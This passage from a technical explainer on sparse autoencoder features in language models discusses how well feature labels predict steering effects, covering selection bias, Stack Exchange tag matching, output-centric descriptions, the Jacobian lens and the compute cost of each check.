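The selection method probably exaggerates the gains. For each SAE, the researchers formed several sets of features, such as the top one, two or five in each direction, measured how well each set steered, and kept the best. Keeping the best of several sets would raise the score even if the sets were chosen at random. Suppose one feature in eight has a steering score of 1 and the rest have 0, for an average of 0.125. The best of ten randomly chosen features would then have an expected score of 0.74. The real sets were often larger and overlapped, so the effect would be smaller. A control with random sets of the same sizes would show how much of the gain comes from the measure itself.

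After selection, the agreement between interpretability and steering almost disappeared, with a τ of 0.082 and an interval from −0.06 to 0.22. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability can't predict which SAEs will have the best steering features. But the interpretability score is still based on the 100 randomly sampled features, while the new steering score is based on the few they selected. A weaker correlation is expected when the two scores are for different features, and it doesn't show that a clear label is useless for predicting what a selected feature will do.

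### Replacing the automatic labels

The low benchmark scores could also come from bad labels on features that steer well. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this in May 2026 by matching features with tags that people had given to their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Their method has four steps:

1. For each feature, compute the share of tokens in each post on which the feature is active. If the share is above a threshold, count this as a prediction that the post has a particular tag, such as "baseball".
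2. Compare the predictions with the real tags, using a version of the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The researchers adjusted it so that common and rare tags are comparable.
3. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 best matches.

They did this for 11 forums, on subjects from cooking to law, using SAEs with about 131,000 features at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B. They then tried 20 steering strengths on 20 instructions for each match. (They describe the original benchmark as using the same strength for all features, but its paper says that the researchers chose the best strength separately for each concept.)

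For several forums, the average steering score was about the same as the benchmark's LoRA scores for this model (around 0.6), far above the original SAE results but below prompting. According to the paper's title, SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The results support this for some baselines but not for prompting, the simplest one. Only the comparison with prompting uses the same tags, since the LoRA scores come from the original concepts and from other layers.

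Prompting also scored higher with the tags than with Neuronpedia's labels. Since prompting doesn't use the SAE, this suggests that the tags were easier concepts for the model to include or for the judge to recognise. Filtering features can raise scores in the same way if it removes difficult concepts.

But easier concepts don't explain the whole improvement. Steering had a much lower concept rating than prompting with randomly chosen Neuronpedia labels, but with the tags it introduced the expected subject almost as well as telling the model to include it. The chosen features also did better than random ones when the researchers scored both against their original Neuronpedia labels, so the matching selected better features as well as better names for them.

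Removing the output score from the method made only a modest difference, which surprised the researchers. Features chosen using only activations and tags still usually had the effects their tags suggested. This shows that a careful match between a feature's activity and a common subject can be good evidence of its effect in practice, at least for the best 50 matches from a very large SAE. The result is consistent with the proof by Guo and colleagues that activations can't guarantee a causal effect.

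They had tuned the method on layer 32 with seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums were a fairer test. The results there were broadly similar. The method didn't transfer to Llama 3.1 8B, which they couldn't steer well with public SAEs.

The judge missed connections that a person would probably see, which would lower the scores. With an ornithology feature, the model wrote a biography that described Walt Disney as a plain, mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. The judge also gave 0 to a "Spain" feature after the model wrote a code comment in Spanish.

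### Describing the output as well as the input

A label can also be wrong about steering because it describes only the texts that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three ways of giving a language model the information it needs to write a label:

- MaxAct uses texts that strongly activate the feature, as most automatic labels do.
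- VocabProj uses the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens from the logit lens.
- TokenChange clamps the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and uses the 20 tokens whose logits rise the most and the 20 whose logits fall the most, on average.

They also tried combinations, either giving the labelling model several kinds of data at once or joining finished labels. In their leading example, a feature is active on sentences about competition in business and finance but promotes the concept of war. Neither description is complete, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

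Each label had to pass two tests. In the input test, a language model that saw only the label wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers steered with the feature and with two random features, collecting 12 short texts for each. A judge had to identify which of the three sets matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Like Paulo and colleagues, the researchers matched steering strengths by their effect on the next-token probabilities.

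For residual stream SAEs in Gemma 2 2B, the judge identified the right set for 49.2% of the MaxAct labels, 54.9% of the TokenChange labels and 56.5% of the VocabProj labels. Labels based on activating texts therefore carry some information about steering. If the judge recognised the right answer for some features and guessed for the rest, it recognised about 24% with MaxAct and 35% with VocabProj. These figures are low for such an easy comparison, because two random features usually concern quite different subjects. But the sample included 40 features from every layer of each SAE, and a person choosing features would skip many of them.

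The order was reversed on the input test. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, MaxAct labels passed 85.6% of the time, compared with 74% for TokenChange and 71.2% for VocabProj. Combining all three kinds of information usually gave the best results on both tests. In Gemma 2, combinations were 6% to 10% better than the best single method.

These experiments tested whether people would have a better description of each feature's effect, not whether the features would steer better. A better description would still help someone looking for a feature that makes a model write about war, because a search of ordinary labels would miss a feature that has this effect but is labeled only as being about business. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used output descriptions to find texts that activate features thought to be dead, which had no known activating examples from which to write an ordinary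 label.

Labels based on both activations and logits don't always add much to labels based on activations alone. For a Gemma 2 2B feature at layer 16, Neuronpedia has one label based on activating tokens, "JavaScript and jQuery code snippets and references". It has two more from methods that, judging by their names, use both activations and logits. All three labels are about jQuery, a JavaScript library.

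### The Jacobian lens

In 2026 Neuronpedia added the Jacobian lens, a technique from Anthropic that estimates which words an internal vector tends to make the model produce. Instead of skipping the layers between the vector and the output, as the logit lens does, the Jacobian lens replaces them with a matrix that represents their average effect. The formula in *jspace-lenses*, an open replication, is

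J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

Here h is the residual stream vector at one layer and token, and h_final is the vector after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. Each entry of J is the rate at which one entry of h_final changes as one entry of h increases, averaged over many prompts and token positions. Norm is the model's final rescaling step, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. Each model needs its own fitted lens, according to Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page.

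Using a feature's decoder direction in place of h would give a new version of the top logits panel. In one of the earlier bridge examples, a later layer removed three quarters of any push. The logit lens would still give an estimate of 1.6 for how much each unit of push raises the logit for "bridge", while the Jacobian matrix would give the correct estimate, 0.4, before rescaling. The new panel could also list years where the old one listed months, if later layers usually turned a signal for a month into a prediction of a year.

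But J is an average gradient, so it describes the effects of small pushes and treats each direction as having the same effect in every context. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects of many features point in nearly unrelated directions across contexts. The average of such a feature's effects could be close to zero, or could fail to describe its effect well in any context.

Some evidence comes from interventions on the directions that the lens finds. The *Jacobian Lens Playground* describes an operation from Anthropic's paper that swaps two of the lens's coordinates and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. *J-Space*, an explanation of the work, describes an experiment in which an intervention made Claude answer "Victor Hugo" to a question about a Spanish passage, yet Claude still continued the passage in good Spanish rather than French. The intervention changed how the model used the language for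 an explicit answer, but not the language it wrote in.

*JLence*, an independent reproduction on Qwen and Gemma models, checked its calculated gradients against the effects of small real changes and found agreement within about 1% to 2%. This confirms the arithmetic, but not whether the lens's tokens for an SAE feature match the text the model writes when steered with that feature at an ordinary strength. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls the lens "a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens". That is plausible for reading a model's activity, but the lens remains untested as a way to choose features for steering.

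### What each check costs

The checks differ greatly in how many forward passes, or ordinary runs of the model, they need. Writing an answer takes about one forward pass per token, although each takes fairly little compute because the model can reuse earlier computations.

| Check | Cost per feature | Cost shared by all features |
|---|---|---|
| Top logits, or VocabProj | No passes, one matrix multiplication | None |
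| Jacobian lens | No passes, two matrix multiplications | Many backward passes, once per model |
| Attribution | A small calculation per prompt | One forward and one backward pass per prompt |
| Output score | One forward pass | At most one forward pass |
| Δ Token Confidence | One forward pass | One forward pass |
| TokenChange | 32 forward passes | 32 forward passes |
| Output test for a label | 12 texts, up to 300 forward passes | None |
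| Full steering benchmark | 140 answers, up to 17,920 forward passes | None |

Labelling and judging take extra compute because another language model has to read the examples or rate the answers. The two single-pass tests use the same prompt for every feature, so they can reuse the unsteered run.

Fitting a Jacobian lens takes a lot of compute, but checking each feature afterward takes almost none. The Llama lens in *jspace-lenses* used 1,000 prompts and 32 random projections, or about 32,000 backward passes if each projection takes one per prompt. According to the *Jacobian Lens Playground*, about 100 prompts are enough for a useful first lens.

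Running a full steering test on every feature still takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues needed 15 to 23 hours on two GPUs to test 100 features from one SAE at only six steering strengths, or 9 to 14 minutes per feature. Interpretability scores for a whole SAE took 8 to 12 minutes.
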